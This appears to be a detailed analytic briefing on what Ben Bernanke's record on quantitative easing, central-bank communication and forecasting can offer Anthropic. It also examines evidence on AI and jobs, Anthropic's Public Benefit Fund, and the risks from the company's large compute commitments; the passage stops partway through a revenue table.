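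Bernanke replied that investors had expected QE2. In a survey before the announcement, bond dealers put the chance of more purchases at 88%, so most of the effect was already in prices. A better test uses news that investors did not expect. When the Fed announced QE2, it also disclosed that bonds maturing in 10 to 30 years would make up only about 6% of its purchases, down from 15% in earlier rounds. Those bonds promptly fell in price relative to shorter-term ones, as expected if the Fed's purchases affect prices.

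The law barred the Fed from buying securities backed by unusually large, or "jumbo", home loans. QE1 lowered mortgage rates in general by more than a percentage point, but lowered jumbo rates by only about half as much. QE2, which included no mortgage securities, did not produce this gap.

The effects also seem to have lasted. Bernanke cited an estimate by the economist Jane Ihrig and colleagues that the purchases were holding the ten-year yield down by more than 1.2 percentage points in October 2014 and by about one point at the end of 2015.

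The effect of lower yields on the economy is harder to estimate. Three economists using the Fed's own model estimated that QE and forward guidance together had reduced unemployment by about 1.25 percentage points by early 2015, but had done little before 2011. Other researchers estimated that the policies were equivalent to cutting short-term rates by anywhere from about one percentage point to more than five. The lowest of these estimates, by Janice Eberly, James Stock and Jonathan Wright, implies that the Fed made up for only a fifth of the stimulus lost because rates could not go below zero.

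Bernanke's simulations suggested that in future recessions the two tools could stimulate the economy as much as an extra rate cut of three percentage points. The simulations assumed that the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy, is 2–3%. If it is much lower, he wrote, governments may have to do more through taxes and spending. He was judging his own policies, but he reported the less favorable studies and concluded that the tools had not fully made up for the zero limit on interest rates. He also admitted that policymakers had been too cautious at first.

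### Inflation, inequality and asset prices

In November 2010, about two dozen economists, investors and commentators published an open letter to Bernanke warning that QE2 risked debasing the currency and causing inflation. Inflation averaged about 1.4% a year from 2012 to 2019, below the Fed's target. The warning relied on the idea that more money means higher prices, but banks mostly kept the new reserves because they lost little by doing so when rates were near zero.

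Inflation did rise after the Fed bought far more bonds during the pandemic, with consumer prices up 9.1% in the year to June 2022. The purchases can't be the whole explanation, since governments had also sent households large sums, supply chains had broken down and energy prices had soared. But Bernanke's lecture is open to criticism because he had urged the Fed to consider "makeup" policies, which promise to let inflation run above target for a while after it has been too low. The Fed adopted a version in August 2020 and abandoned it five years later, after critics had blamed the policy for a slow response to rising prices. Bernanke himself said in May 2022 that the slow response had been a mistake.

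Critics say QE worsens inequality because it raises the price of shares and houses, which the rich mostly own, while savers earn almost nothing on their deposits. US share prices more than doubled between their low in March 2009 and Bernanke's departure in early 2014. Bernanke replied that QE also created jobs, and that research almost unanimously finds a small overall effect on inequality. He conceded that the argument is somewhat more plausible for wealth than for income. Unemployment had fallen from 10% to 6.6% by the time he left, which helped people who owned no shares, though QE caused only part of that fall.

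His answer on losses has held up less well. A central bank that owns long-term bonds can lose money when rates rise, because it must pay banks more on their reserves while its bonds pay the same. Bernanke pointed out that the Fed had sent the Treasury about $800 billion in profits between 2009 and 2018. When rates rose in 2022, the Fed began to lose money, and by the end of 2024 its accumulated losses exceeded $200 billion. Most of the losses came from bonds it bought after 2020, but Bernanke had recommended making bond-buying a permanent tool.

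He was least confident about financial stability, the one area where he thought the harm might be serious. Low interest rates encourage people to take risks, which is useful in a slump but dangerous if it goes too far. He wanted regulators to deal with that danger first, and acknowledged that the US had weaker tools for restraining credit booms than Britain or Canada. On the benefits, Brookings' *Ben Bernanke's contributions to economics* reports that the economist Emi Nakamura argued that without the tools Bernanke gave the Fed, the start of the pandemic would have led to a financial crisis.

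### Press conferences and the inflation target

Policies that depend on what people expect work better when the central bank explains them well. On 27 April 2011 Bernanke held the first regular press conference by a Fed chair. Until then, chairs had mostly relied on short written statements, speeches and testimony to Congress. He held four a year, and since 2019 the Fed has held one after every scheduled policy meeting.

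In January 2012 the Fed announced an inflation target of 2%. Bernanke had promoted such targets as an academic, arguing that people who know the goal and trust the central bank to reach it will set prices and wages accordingly. A target also made QE less risky, because it gave the public a reason to believe that the Fed would control inflation. Some Democrats in Congress had worried that the Fed would neglect jobs. The Fed gave employment equal standing in its statement but set no number for it, because the lowest sustainable unemployment rate changes over time and nobody can measure it directly.

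At the same meeting, the Fed began to publish each policymaker's forecast of interest rates. Investors can learn something about the committee's thinking from these forecasts, but they can also misjudge its plans, because the forecasts are anonymous and don't bind anyone.

### The taper tantrum

In May 2013 the Fed was buying $85 billion of bonds a month. Bernanke told Congress that it might slow its purchases within the next few meetings if the economy kept improving, and in June he described a possible timetable at a press conference. Although the Fed had not yet reduced its purchases, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by nearly a percentage point over several months, and the rate on a typical 30-year mortgage went from about 3.4% to 4.6%. Investors also pulled money out of India, Brazil and other emerging economies, whose currencies fell sharply.

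Bernanke had tried to explain that buying fewer bonds was different from raising interest rates. But investors had learned to treat the purchases as a sign that rates would stay low, so when he talked about ending them, they also expected earlier rate increases. In his lecture, he cited the episode as evidence that such signals can be powerful and as a warning that even sophisticated investors can misunderstand a central bank.

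In September the Fed surprised investors again by not slowing its purchases, partly because borrowing had become more expensive. In December it made the first cut, of $10 billion a month. This time it also promised to keep its short-term rate near zero until well after unemployment fell below 6.5%, and markets stayed calm. The contrast suggests that the trouble in the summer came more from how investors understood the policy than from the policy itself.

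### Congress and the Dodd-Frank Act

The rescues made the Fed unpopular with both parties. In January 2010 the Senate confirmed Bernanke for a second term by 70 votes to 30, the most votes against a Fed chair until then. In September 2011 the four most senior Republicans in Congress wrote to him opposing further stimulus. Two days later the Fed went ahead with its plan to exchange short-term bonds for longer-term ones.

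The main fight over independence concerned audits. Outside auditors already checked the Fed's accounts, but a 1978 law barred Congress's audit office from reviewing decisions about interest rates. Representative Ron Paul wanted to lift that ban. Bernanke argued that politicians would use such reviews to punish decisions they disliked. He also said that investors who expected political interference would expect higher inflation and demand higher interest rates. The House passed Paul's bill in 2012 by 327 votes to 98, but the Senate never voted on it.

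Bernanke accepted that the Fed, though independent, had to explain how it pursued the goals Congress set for it. Lending to particular firms was harder to defend on these grounds because, like government spending, it put public money at risk.

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress's main response to the crisis, reflected that distinction. It ended emergency loans to individual firms, required the Treasury secretary's approval for broader lending programs, and ordered a one-time audit of the crisis loans. The Fed also had to name the firms that had borrowed from it. Congress gave a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau the job of writing consumer protection rules, including the mortgage rules that the Fed had been slow to tighten.

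But the Fed gained more supervisory power than it lost. The act required it to set stricter standards for the largest banks and stress-test them every year. It also made the Fed the supervisor of any other financial firm that a new council of regulators judged capable of threatening the financial system. An early Senate draft would have taken away nearly all of the Fed's bank supervision. Bernanke lobbied against it, arguing that a central bank needs the knowledge it gains from supervising banks to set interest rates well and to lend in a crisis. Congress mostly accepted his argument, despite the supervisory failures he had admitted.

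### The Bank of England's forecasts

UK inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above what the Bank of England had forecast in mid-2021. In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Bernanke to review how it makes and uses forecasts "in times of high uncertainty from big shocks and structural change". He and a small team held about 60 interviews and compared the Bank with six other central banks. He also spent three weeks at the Bank before its November 2023 interest rate decision and sat in on the meetings where the nine-member Monetary Policy Committee made that decision.

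Bernanke concluded in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) that the Bank's forecasts had been bad but no worse than those of other forecasters. The table gives the typical error in forecasts of inflation one year ahead, in percentage points, with extra weight on large errors.

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Q2 2021–Q3 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
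| Private forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |

Nobody had predicted the war in Ukraine or its effect on gas prices, so he thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable. He was much more critical of how the Bank produced its forecasts. Some key software was out of date, and staff had to copy results from one model to another by hand. They had patched the system so often that they could not easily use it to test different assumptions. They were too busy with the next forecast to repair the models, and the weak tools slowed each forecast.

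The Bank also started each forecast from the previous one and made small adjustments. That works well in calm times, but it can hide changes in the economy. When a model gave implausible results, staff and committee members overrode it with their own judgment. Bernanke considered judgment essential, but thought that a constant need to correct a model suggested a problem with the model or with the forecasters' view of the economy.

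Some errors came from assumptions that the committee did not believe. By convention, the forecast included only government policies that had already been announced. In February 2021 it left out an extension of the program that paid furloughed workers, although most people expected one. The government soon extended the program, and unemployment was lower than forecast. The Bank also assumed that its own interest rate would follow the path investors expected, even when the committee had other plans.

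### Scenarios instead of a single forecast

The best known of Bernanke's 12 recommendations is that the Bank should supplement its main forecast with scenarios, which work through what would happen if, for example, energy prices jumped or workers demanded larger raises. Scenarios let policymakers compare the harm different mistakes would do. If high inflation would do much more damage than a slightly weaker economy, they might raise rates as a precaution even though the main forecast looks fine. Publishing scenarios also shows the public how the committee would respond if events departed from the main forecast, a kind of forward guidance that doesn't depend on one prediction.

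He also recommended that the Bank:

- replace its main economic model, called COMPASS, or thoroughly rebuild it
- have staff regularly explain large forecast errors, especially those that outside shocks don't account for
- drop its "fan charts", which show the range of likely outcomes as a widening band, because they had weak foundations and the public paid little attention to them
- repair its software and models first, and change its public communication cautiously

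Reactions to Bernanke's review of forecasting at the Bank of England were mixed. *The Bernanke Review* (Aikman and Barwell, 2024) collected responses from economists who follow the Bank, including Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics, who called Bernanke's review a "huge missed opportunity". A common complaint, as Aikman and Barwell (2026) later summarized, was that Bernanke did not say whether the committee should publish its preferred interest rate path, as some other central banks do. He had discussed the idea but thought it important enough to leave for the Bank to decide later.

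### What the Bank has changed

The Bank committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes the new approach. The committee now considers a wider range of models and data, and uses scenarios where they help. Since November 2025, each member has also had space in the published minutes to explain their vote. The Bank decided to keep fan charts for the time being, but to base them only on past forecast errors.

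In January 2026 the Bank of England published its first regular study of its own forecasting errors, the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Staff estimated that energy prices explained about half of the peak error in inflation, and other global factors most of the rest. They could not fully explain why inflation then stayed high for so long, and they found that the Bank had been overpredicting unemployment since 2015. Bernanke wanted staff to look for this sort of error, because an outside shock can't explain ten years of misses in one direction. COMPASS was still the Bank's main model, with an improved treatment of energy.

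The scenarios faced their hardest test after war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices in 2026. In April the Bank published three scenarios and no main forecast, which went further than Bernanke had suggested. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, objected that June in a speech, *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He argued that every scenario departs from some baseline, so the Bank still had a central forecast and had merely stopped showing it. He warned that if a central bank doesn't say what it thinks is most likely, markets and commentators will fill the gap. The three scenarios also varied both the energy shock and the response of wages and prices, so readers couldn't tell how much each mattered.

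Taylor supported the review but said new charts and statements were only a small part of what Bernanke had advised. Rebuilding the models was slower and still unfinished. He also wanted the Bank to reconsider using investors' expectations as its path for interest rates, because investors had predicted rates very poorly for 20 years.

By July the Bank of England had brought back its main forecast, alongside two scenarios, in its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). It used the same format in November, when its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecast inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027. In February, before the war, the Bank had expected inflation to fall to about 2% in April and stay close to that.

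## What can he add on AI, jobs and growth?

Bernanke can help Anthropic most with questions about the economy as a whole, such as what happens to spending if AI displaces many workers at once, and what the Fed could do about it. He has less to offer on which jobs AI will replace, a question for specialists in labor markets and in how firms adopt technology. Anthropic knows a lot about how people use Claude, but its data can't show how many jobs AI has eliminated. By late 2026 the US economy showed little sign of the mass unemployment that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned about. Bernanke has said little in public about AI and jobs, and most of it was mildly optimistic.

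### How Anthropic studies work

Anthropic wants Bernanke to help with economic research that centers on the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. To produce them, Anthropic has Claude answer set questions about a sample of anonymized transcripts. The researchers then match each task to the occupation it usually belongs to. For example, a request to check a contract would count as legal work even if a shopkeeper made it.

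In January, Anthropic (2026) added measures of how complex each task was, how much skill the user and Claude brought to it, how much Claude decided for itself, whether the task succeeded, and whether it was for work, study or personal use. The March edition covered a million conversations from one week in February. PPC Land reported that people who had used Claude for six months or longer succeeded more often than newer users, even after the researchers adjusted for the type of task and the model. If people need months to learn to use AI well, it will change jobs more slowly than its abilities alone would suggest. But people who were good at using Claude from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it.

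Anthropic says its Economic Futures Program, which began in 2025, also offers grants to outside researchers and holds policy forums. In June 2026, a month before Bernanke's appointment, the company committed $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund. Fortune (2026) reported that the money would pay for trials and evaluations of promising public policies, and that Anthropic was also starting a $150 million fellowship program for people early in their careers.

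DeVaan, a researcher who has studied donations by the very rich, told Fortune (2026) that "the fox can't guard the henhouse" and that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. The worry is reasonable because Anthropic sells the product whose effects it is measuring. A trustee without equity could reduce the problem by pressing the company to publish unwelcome results, but outsiders would still depend on Anthropic for the data.

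### What the June report found

For the latest edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously instead of for a week at a time, and linked about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. The report contains evidence for two quite different views of what AI will do to jobs.

In ordinary chats, people seemed to work with Claude more than they handed work over to it. Anthropic found that Claude wrote about a third more per turn on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations than on tasks from the worst-paid third, but users also took about 50% more turns. If people stay this involved in the most valuable work, Anthropic argued, AI looks more like a productivity tool than a replacement for them.

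The pattern was different in Claude Code, a product that lets the model carry out long tasks by itself. To produce a blog post or article, a typical chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session took a single human request. Claude also had more autonomy in Claude Code when both products used the same model. So the hopeful finding about chats may describe a way of working that people will abandon as they move to newer products.

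In the survey, more than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10% thought they would probably lose their own jobs in that time, and 38% of those, or about 4% of everyone surveyed, blamed AI. Respondents were much more worried about junior colleagues, and more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

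People who handed the most work to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Anthropic acknowledged that this may be because enthusiasts delegate more. It used the length of time people had been using Claude as a rough measure of enthusiasm and found that it made little difference to the result.

The respondents were far from typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of the US workforce, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied. People who had lost their jobs to AI, or who had never used it, were unlikely to be in the sample.

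### Why usage data can't count lost jobs

Suppose an accounting firm starts using Claude to draft its reports, and each report takes half as long. The firm could lay off accountants, cut its prices and attract enough new clients to keep everyone busy, or let staff check their work more carefully. Claude's records would look much the same in each case, because they show the task and not what the firm did with the time it saved.

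The records also cover only Anthropic's customers. If a bank replaces Claude with a model from OpenAI, the records show a drop even though the bank uses AI as much as before. When a company replaces its customer service department with software built on Claude, the records show the software's traffic but not the workers it replaced. Survey respondents generally said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic's usage figures for their occupations implied, which suggests that the records miss a lot.

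To measure AI's effect on jobs, researchers would need to link AI use to payrolls and compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't. Anthropic knows which businesses buy Claude and how heavily they use it, so it could supply the usage data. Trustees have the right to request information from the company, and Bernanke could ask whether such a study is possible without exposing customers' secrets. According to the June report, Claude's economic impact will ultimately show up in figures such as employment and productivity as much as in Anthropic's own records.

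### Amodei's forecast

Amodei's best-known prediction comes from an interview in Axios's *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025. Axios paraphrased him as saying that AI could wipe out "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". Later versions vary. Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, wrote that Amodei had made the forecast several times and that it could come true in as little as five years, whereas Axios had given five years as the upper limit.

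As originally worded, the forecast runs until May 2030. Each percentage point of US unemployment is about 1.7 million people, so a rise from 4% to 10% would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. Amodei said this *could* happen and Axios gave no probability, so a low unemployment rate in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong.

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, disagreed. He told Thompson that, as he read the data, big changes in employment take a long time to work through an economy. He also argued that AI powerful enough to displace so many people would produce a great deal of growth, which governments could use to create jobs in fields such as teaching and nursing or to subsidize wages there. His first argument is a forecast, and his second depends on governments taking steps they may not take.

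Some economists expect the effects to be smaller as well as slower. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably take over in ten years, just under 5%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 15%. The gain is only about 0.7% over the whole decade. The method is sound, but the 5% comes from research on the AI of 2023, before models could work by themselves for hours, and it now looks much too low.

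Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, gave a reason for doubt that depends less on what the models can do. In the group's *AI and the Human Touch*, he pointed out that people still do many jobs that machines could easily have taken over long ago, sometimes because customers prefer a person. That preference probably protects waiters and therapists better than it protects junior analysts, whose clients may never meet them.

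AI could even help beginners. Fed Governor Michael Barr said in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025) that, in experiments, AI tools had brought less productive workers closer to the level of the best ones. But employers who can get expert-level work from beginners may hire fewer of them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found some evidence for this in US payroll records (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025). Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. Technology firms had also cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic, so the size of AI's contribution is uncertain.

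### What the US economy showed in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That was slightly lower than when Amodei made his forecast, so AI had not yet caused mass unemployment. But the rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it leaves out a graduate who can't find a first job and goes back to school. Young office workers are also too small a group to move the national figure much.

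The loss of 6,000 jobs means almost nothing by itself, because the survey's margin of error is more than 100,000. The wider stall in hiring is more interesting, because employers who expect AI to take over some tasks may well stop hiring before they lay anyone off. But high interest rates, tariffs or a shortage of immigrant workers could have the same effect.

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so the layoffs attributed to AI were about one in 300. The count could be too high, since blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales, or too low, because it misses companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave. Goldman also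 estimated that data center building had raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend. Those jobs outnumber the layoffs, but they mostly go to different people and may disappear when the building stops.

Productivity is a good check on claims that machines are replacing workers on a large scale, because output per hour would soar if companies produced as much as before with far fewer people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is close to the average since the Second World War. AI may still be useful, since the gains from a new technology can take years to appear. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Krugman discussed this puzzle with an economist who had studied it in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* US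 productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent years reorganizing around computers.

Labor's share of income is the most worrying of these figures. In the third quarter, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income (the total income generated by production in the US), and 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). An economist would expect this if AI were moving income from workers to the owners of machines, but the share had been falling for decades before chatbots existed. Huge profits at the companies that make chips and rent out computing power would also lower it, even if nobody lost a job.

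The figures are consistent with AI starting to hurt certain occupations, and perhaps young people's hiring, without yet having a measurable effect on total employment. They are a poor guide to 2030, because the models are improving quickly and companies are still learning to use them.

### What Bernanke has said about AI

Bernanke has long been optimistic about technology. In May 2013, while Fed chair, he told graduating students at Bard College at Simon's Rock that people who expected little more from the computer revolution would probably be proved wrong. *Bernanke forecasts gains from computer technology* (Crutsinger, 2013) reports that he thought inventors had only begun to explore what was possible in fields such as medicine and clean energy.

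He was less optimistic about who would benefit. In a 2017 speech called "When Growth Is Not Enough", he asked why Americans were so dissatisfied when unemployment was only 4.3%. The economist Douglas Campbell, a critic of the speech, summarized Bernanke's reasons as slow growth in typical incomes, declining chances of doing better than one's parents, social breakdown in poor communities and political alienation (Campbell, 2017). This matters for Anthropic because many people can be doing badly even when the figures Bernanke watched as Fed chair look healthy.

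His most detailed comments on AI and jobs come from a 2023 interview with Kearney, in *Real Policymaking Involves a Lot of Other Things Besides Pure Technical Analysis*. Bernanke recalled the British weavers whose jobs disappeared when factories installed automated looms. They were understandably unhappy, he said, but after centuries of such improvements there is still no mass unemployment, because new technologies also created jobs and made existing workers more productive. He thought AI's best potential so far was to help professionals, such as doctors making diagnoses. He expected it to raise productivity and living standards eventually, but said businesses usually take time to absorb a new technology.

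The weavers are a less comforting example than Bernanke made them sound. Britain avoided permanent mass unemployment, but handloom weavers' earnings fell for decades, and many never found work that paid as well. We also can't tell from history whether AI will follow the same pattern, since displaced weavers' children could move into jobs that no machine could do. Bernanke allowed for this, calling his answer the evidence from history and adding that we would have to see.

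*伯南克出山，Anthropic杀死比赛？* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Zimubang on the news site ifeng, attributes a more alarming remark to Bernanke. It quotes him as saying in 2019 that AI differs from the internal combustion engine because it threatens human abilities that earlier machines could not, and that it might replace some surgeons as well as cashiers. The quotation is in Chinese and has no traceable English original, so it is weak evidence of what he believed.

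Since joining the Trust, Bernanke seems to have published nothing substantial on the subject. His statement in July 2026 didn't mention jobs, and Yicai's report that he was worried about white-collar employment is second-hand. The 2023 interview is therefore the best guide to his views, but he gave it before AI agents could do hours of office work by themselves, and he may well have changed his mind since.

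### Questions for a macroeconomist

Anthropic's researchers mostly study tasks and occupations. Bernanke spent his career on the economy as a whole, and some effects of AI on jobs appear only at that level.

For example, AI could reduce total spending by shifting income from workers to shareholders. If it displaced a million workers who earned $60,000 each, their employers might keep the $60 billion as profit. The workers might cut their spending by 80 cents for every dollar of lost pay, while shareholders, who are richer, might spend only 20 cents of each extra dollar. Total spending would then fall by $36 billion, or about 0.1% of US output. With 10 million displaced workers, the fall would be more than 1%, enough to put other people out of work. Lower prices or heavy investment in data centers could offset the fall.

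Debt could make the harm from job losses worse. Office workers often have large mortgages, and a family that loses a good salary still owes the same amount. It would probably cut its spending sharply, and Bernanke found that indebted households did this in the Depression. A bank's mortgage data might show this danger, which Anthropic's records of Claude's use would not.

He also understands the limits of monetary policy. He told Kearney that the Fed really has only one instrument, which eases or tightens financial conditions for everybody at once. Lower interest rates can restore lost spending, but they can't get a law firm to hire junior staff for work a machine now does. If AI makes many people's skills obsolete, some unemployment will remain until they retrain, move or retire. A central bank that keeps cutting rates to eliminate that unemployment will mostly cause inflation. Bernanke blamed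 the policymakers of the 1970s for much the same mistake.

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's current chair, already faces this problem. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) summarizes three possible paths he described on 16 November 2026 for an economy transformed by AI. In the best one, growth is high and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In the second, growth is just as strong, but automation raises unemployment. In the third, AI investments disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows. Unemployment rises in both the second and third, but lower interest rates would help much more in the third.

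Fed officials disagree on whether AI is a reason to raise or lower rates today. Warsh had argued that AI would let the economy grow faster without inflation, which could allow the Fed to cut rates. But Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reported that many of Warsh's colleagues blamed data center construction for accelerating prices, and that many had signaled support for more rate increases.

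How fast AI eliminates jobs may matter more than how many it eliminates. If AI eliminated 10 million US jobs over 20 years, that would add about 42,000 layoffs a month, a small increase on the usual 1.5 million or more. The same losses over two years would add more than 400,000 a month, as in a severe recession. Bernanke can explain why the second case is so much more dangerous. Labor economists and people who study business technology are better qualified than he is to say which case is likelier, because that depends on how fast companies reorganize and how easily a displaced paralegal can learn another trade.

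His experience with forecasts could help Anthropic discuss job losses more usefully. He advised the Bank of England to publish scenarios alongside its main forecast and to explain its large errors. Amodei warned of a range of outcomes but didn't say how likely they were or what would cause them. Anthropic could instead publish a few scenarios like Warsh's, name the figures that would point to each, and report every year on what it got wrong.

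### Paying displaced workers

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, which might one day pay people who lose their jobs to AI. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company will commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approve, and that the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the Fund and did not set it up as a charity, so that the Fund could give money in more ways, including directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic gave job losses as an example of a problem that might need bolder approaches than the research to which it had already committed $200 million.

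The Fund is separate from the Trust, Kahn reported, so Bernanke doesn't control it. But trustees advise the board and choose most of the directors who will decide whether to add shares.

When Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, 5% of the company was worth about $75 billion. That is an enormous sum for a company to give away, but if unemployment rose to 10%, it would cover only a single payment of about $7,500 to each additional unemployed person. Spending it all in one year would add about 0.2% to US demand. A macroeconomist would probably tell the board that the Fund can't protect the national economy and could do more good by testing ways to help displaced workers that governments could later afford to copy.

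Bernanke could also raise the risk of the Fund holding Anthropic's shares. If AI succeeds and displaces many workers, the shares will probably rise, and the Fund will have the most money when people need it most. But in Warsh's third scenario, the shares fall while unemployment rises, so the Fund shrinks as more people need it. The Fund could guard against this by selling some shares early and buying safe assets such as Treasury bonds, but it would give up part of the growth that Anthropic presents as the design's main attraction.

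Deciding who should receive the money is harder, and he would need help with it. A US program for workers hurt by foreign trade required them to show that imports had contributed to the loss of their jobs. Proving that AI was responsible would often be more difficult, especially for a young person whom nobody hired. The Fund could avoid the question by helping everyone in the occupations or towns with the largest losses, but it would then pay some people whom AI never harmed. Labor economists have spent decades studying which kinds of support get people back to work, and the board should hear from them before it pays anyone.

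## What can knowledge of financial crises add on AI's systemic risks?

AI could disrupt the financial system through the debt that pays for data centers, cyberattacks on banks, or mistakes that many firms make at once because they use the same few models. Bernanke's research and experience apply most directly to the debt. They are also relevant to emergency planning, because in 2008 officials often didn't know who was exposed to a failing firm and sometimes lacked clear legal power to act. But central banks stop panics by lending, which can't fix a model that pursues harmful aims or recover one that thieves have copied.

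### Who pays for the data centers?

AI developers need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, and rent most of it. A data center takes years to plan and build, so a developer that wants capacity in 2029 has to sign a contract long before it knows what it will earn that year. The supplier can use the contract to borrow the money to build. The lenders, which include bond funds, insurers and banks, then depend on rent from a developer they may never have dealt with.

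Large technology companies used to pay for most AI infrastructure out of profits. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that this infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside investors, mostly as loans. By November 2026, the Bank expected the biggest data center owners to issue more than $305 billion of bonds that year, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank estimated their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

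An off-balance-sheet commitment is a promise a company makes but doesn't count as debt in its accounts. For example, a technology company might set up a separate legal entity that borrows money to build a data center, and promise to rent the building or cover the lenders' losses. Investors can't easily add up such promises. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

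Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are "circular" because the three companies have invested in Anthropic and also hold contracts to sell it $269 billion of compute (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon would lose sales and the value of its investment at the same time. Google can also tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets, so some of that money might not arrive when Anthropic needed it most.

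Broadcom supplies chips and also acts as a lender. Rijo found that it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, or IOUs, instead of cash rent for its chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The rate is 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent to their customers in the late 1990s and lost billions when many of those customers failed.

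### Anthropic's promises and its revenue

Shortly after Anthropic published its prospectus, Mowshowitz put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which made the commitments equal to about 12 years of revenue at that rate. Both figures soon rose. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment on 2 November gave the quarter's revenue as $16.96 billion. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that another on 10 November put purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute, at $900.9 billion. That is a little over 13 years of revenue at the updated rate.

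Anthropic doesn't owe the money all at once, so the comparison sounds worse than it is. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. The total due reaches $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Revenue has also been growing, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 12 times as high as a year earlier. But growth is slowing. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then rose by 47% in the third.

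The first year's computing bill of $70.7 billion is a better guide to the danger than the total. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion, so it has to keep growing just to pay for computing, before it pays its staff.

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage. Many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, roughly one-eightieth of its commitments to suppliers. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign longer contracts with minimum payments.

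A bank can suffer a run because its assets are long-term but its lenders can withdraw their money at any time. Anthropic has long-term bills and depends on customers who can leave at any time. Its suppliers can't all demand $900 billion at once, so it can't suffer a run in the usual sense. Losing customers would hurt it more slowly, which would give it time to raise money or renegotiate.

### What would a fall in revenue do?

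A generous estimate of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments is about $200 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $122 billion, while Mowshowitz counted $131 billion. The share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), though some of that may have gone to existing stockholders who sold.

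Suppose Anthropic's revenue changed suddenly in October 2026 and then stayed at the new level until the end of 2030. The table compares that revenue with the compute commitments over the same period, assuming Anthropic pays evenly after the first year and has no other costs.

| Revenue compared with the third-quarter pace | Revenue per year | Shortfall by the end of 2030 | When $200 billion runs out |
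| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | $68 billion | $163 billion | After 2030 |
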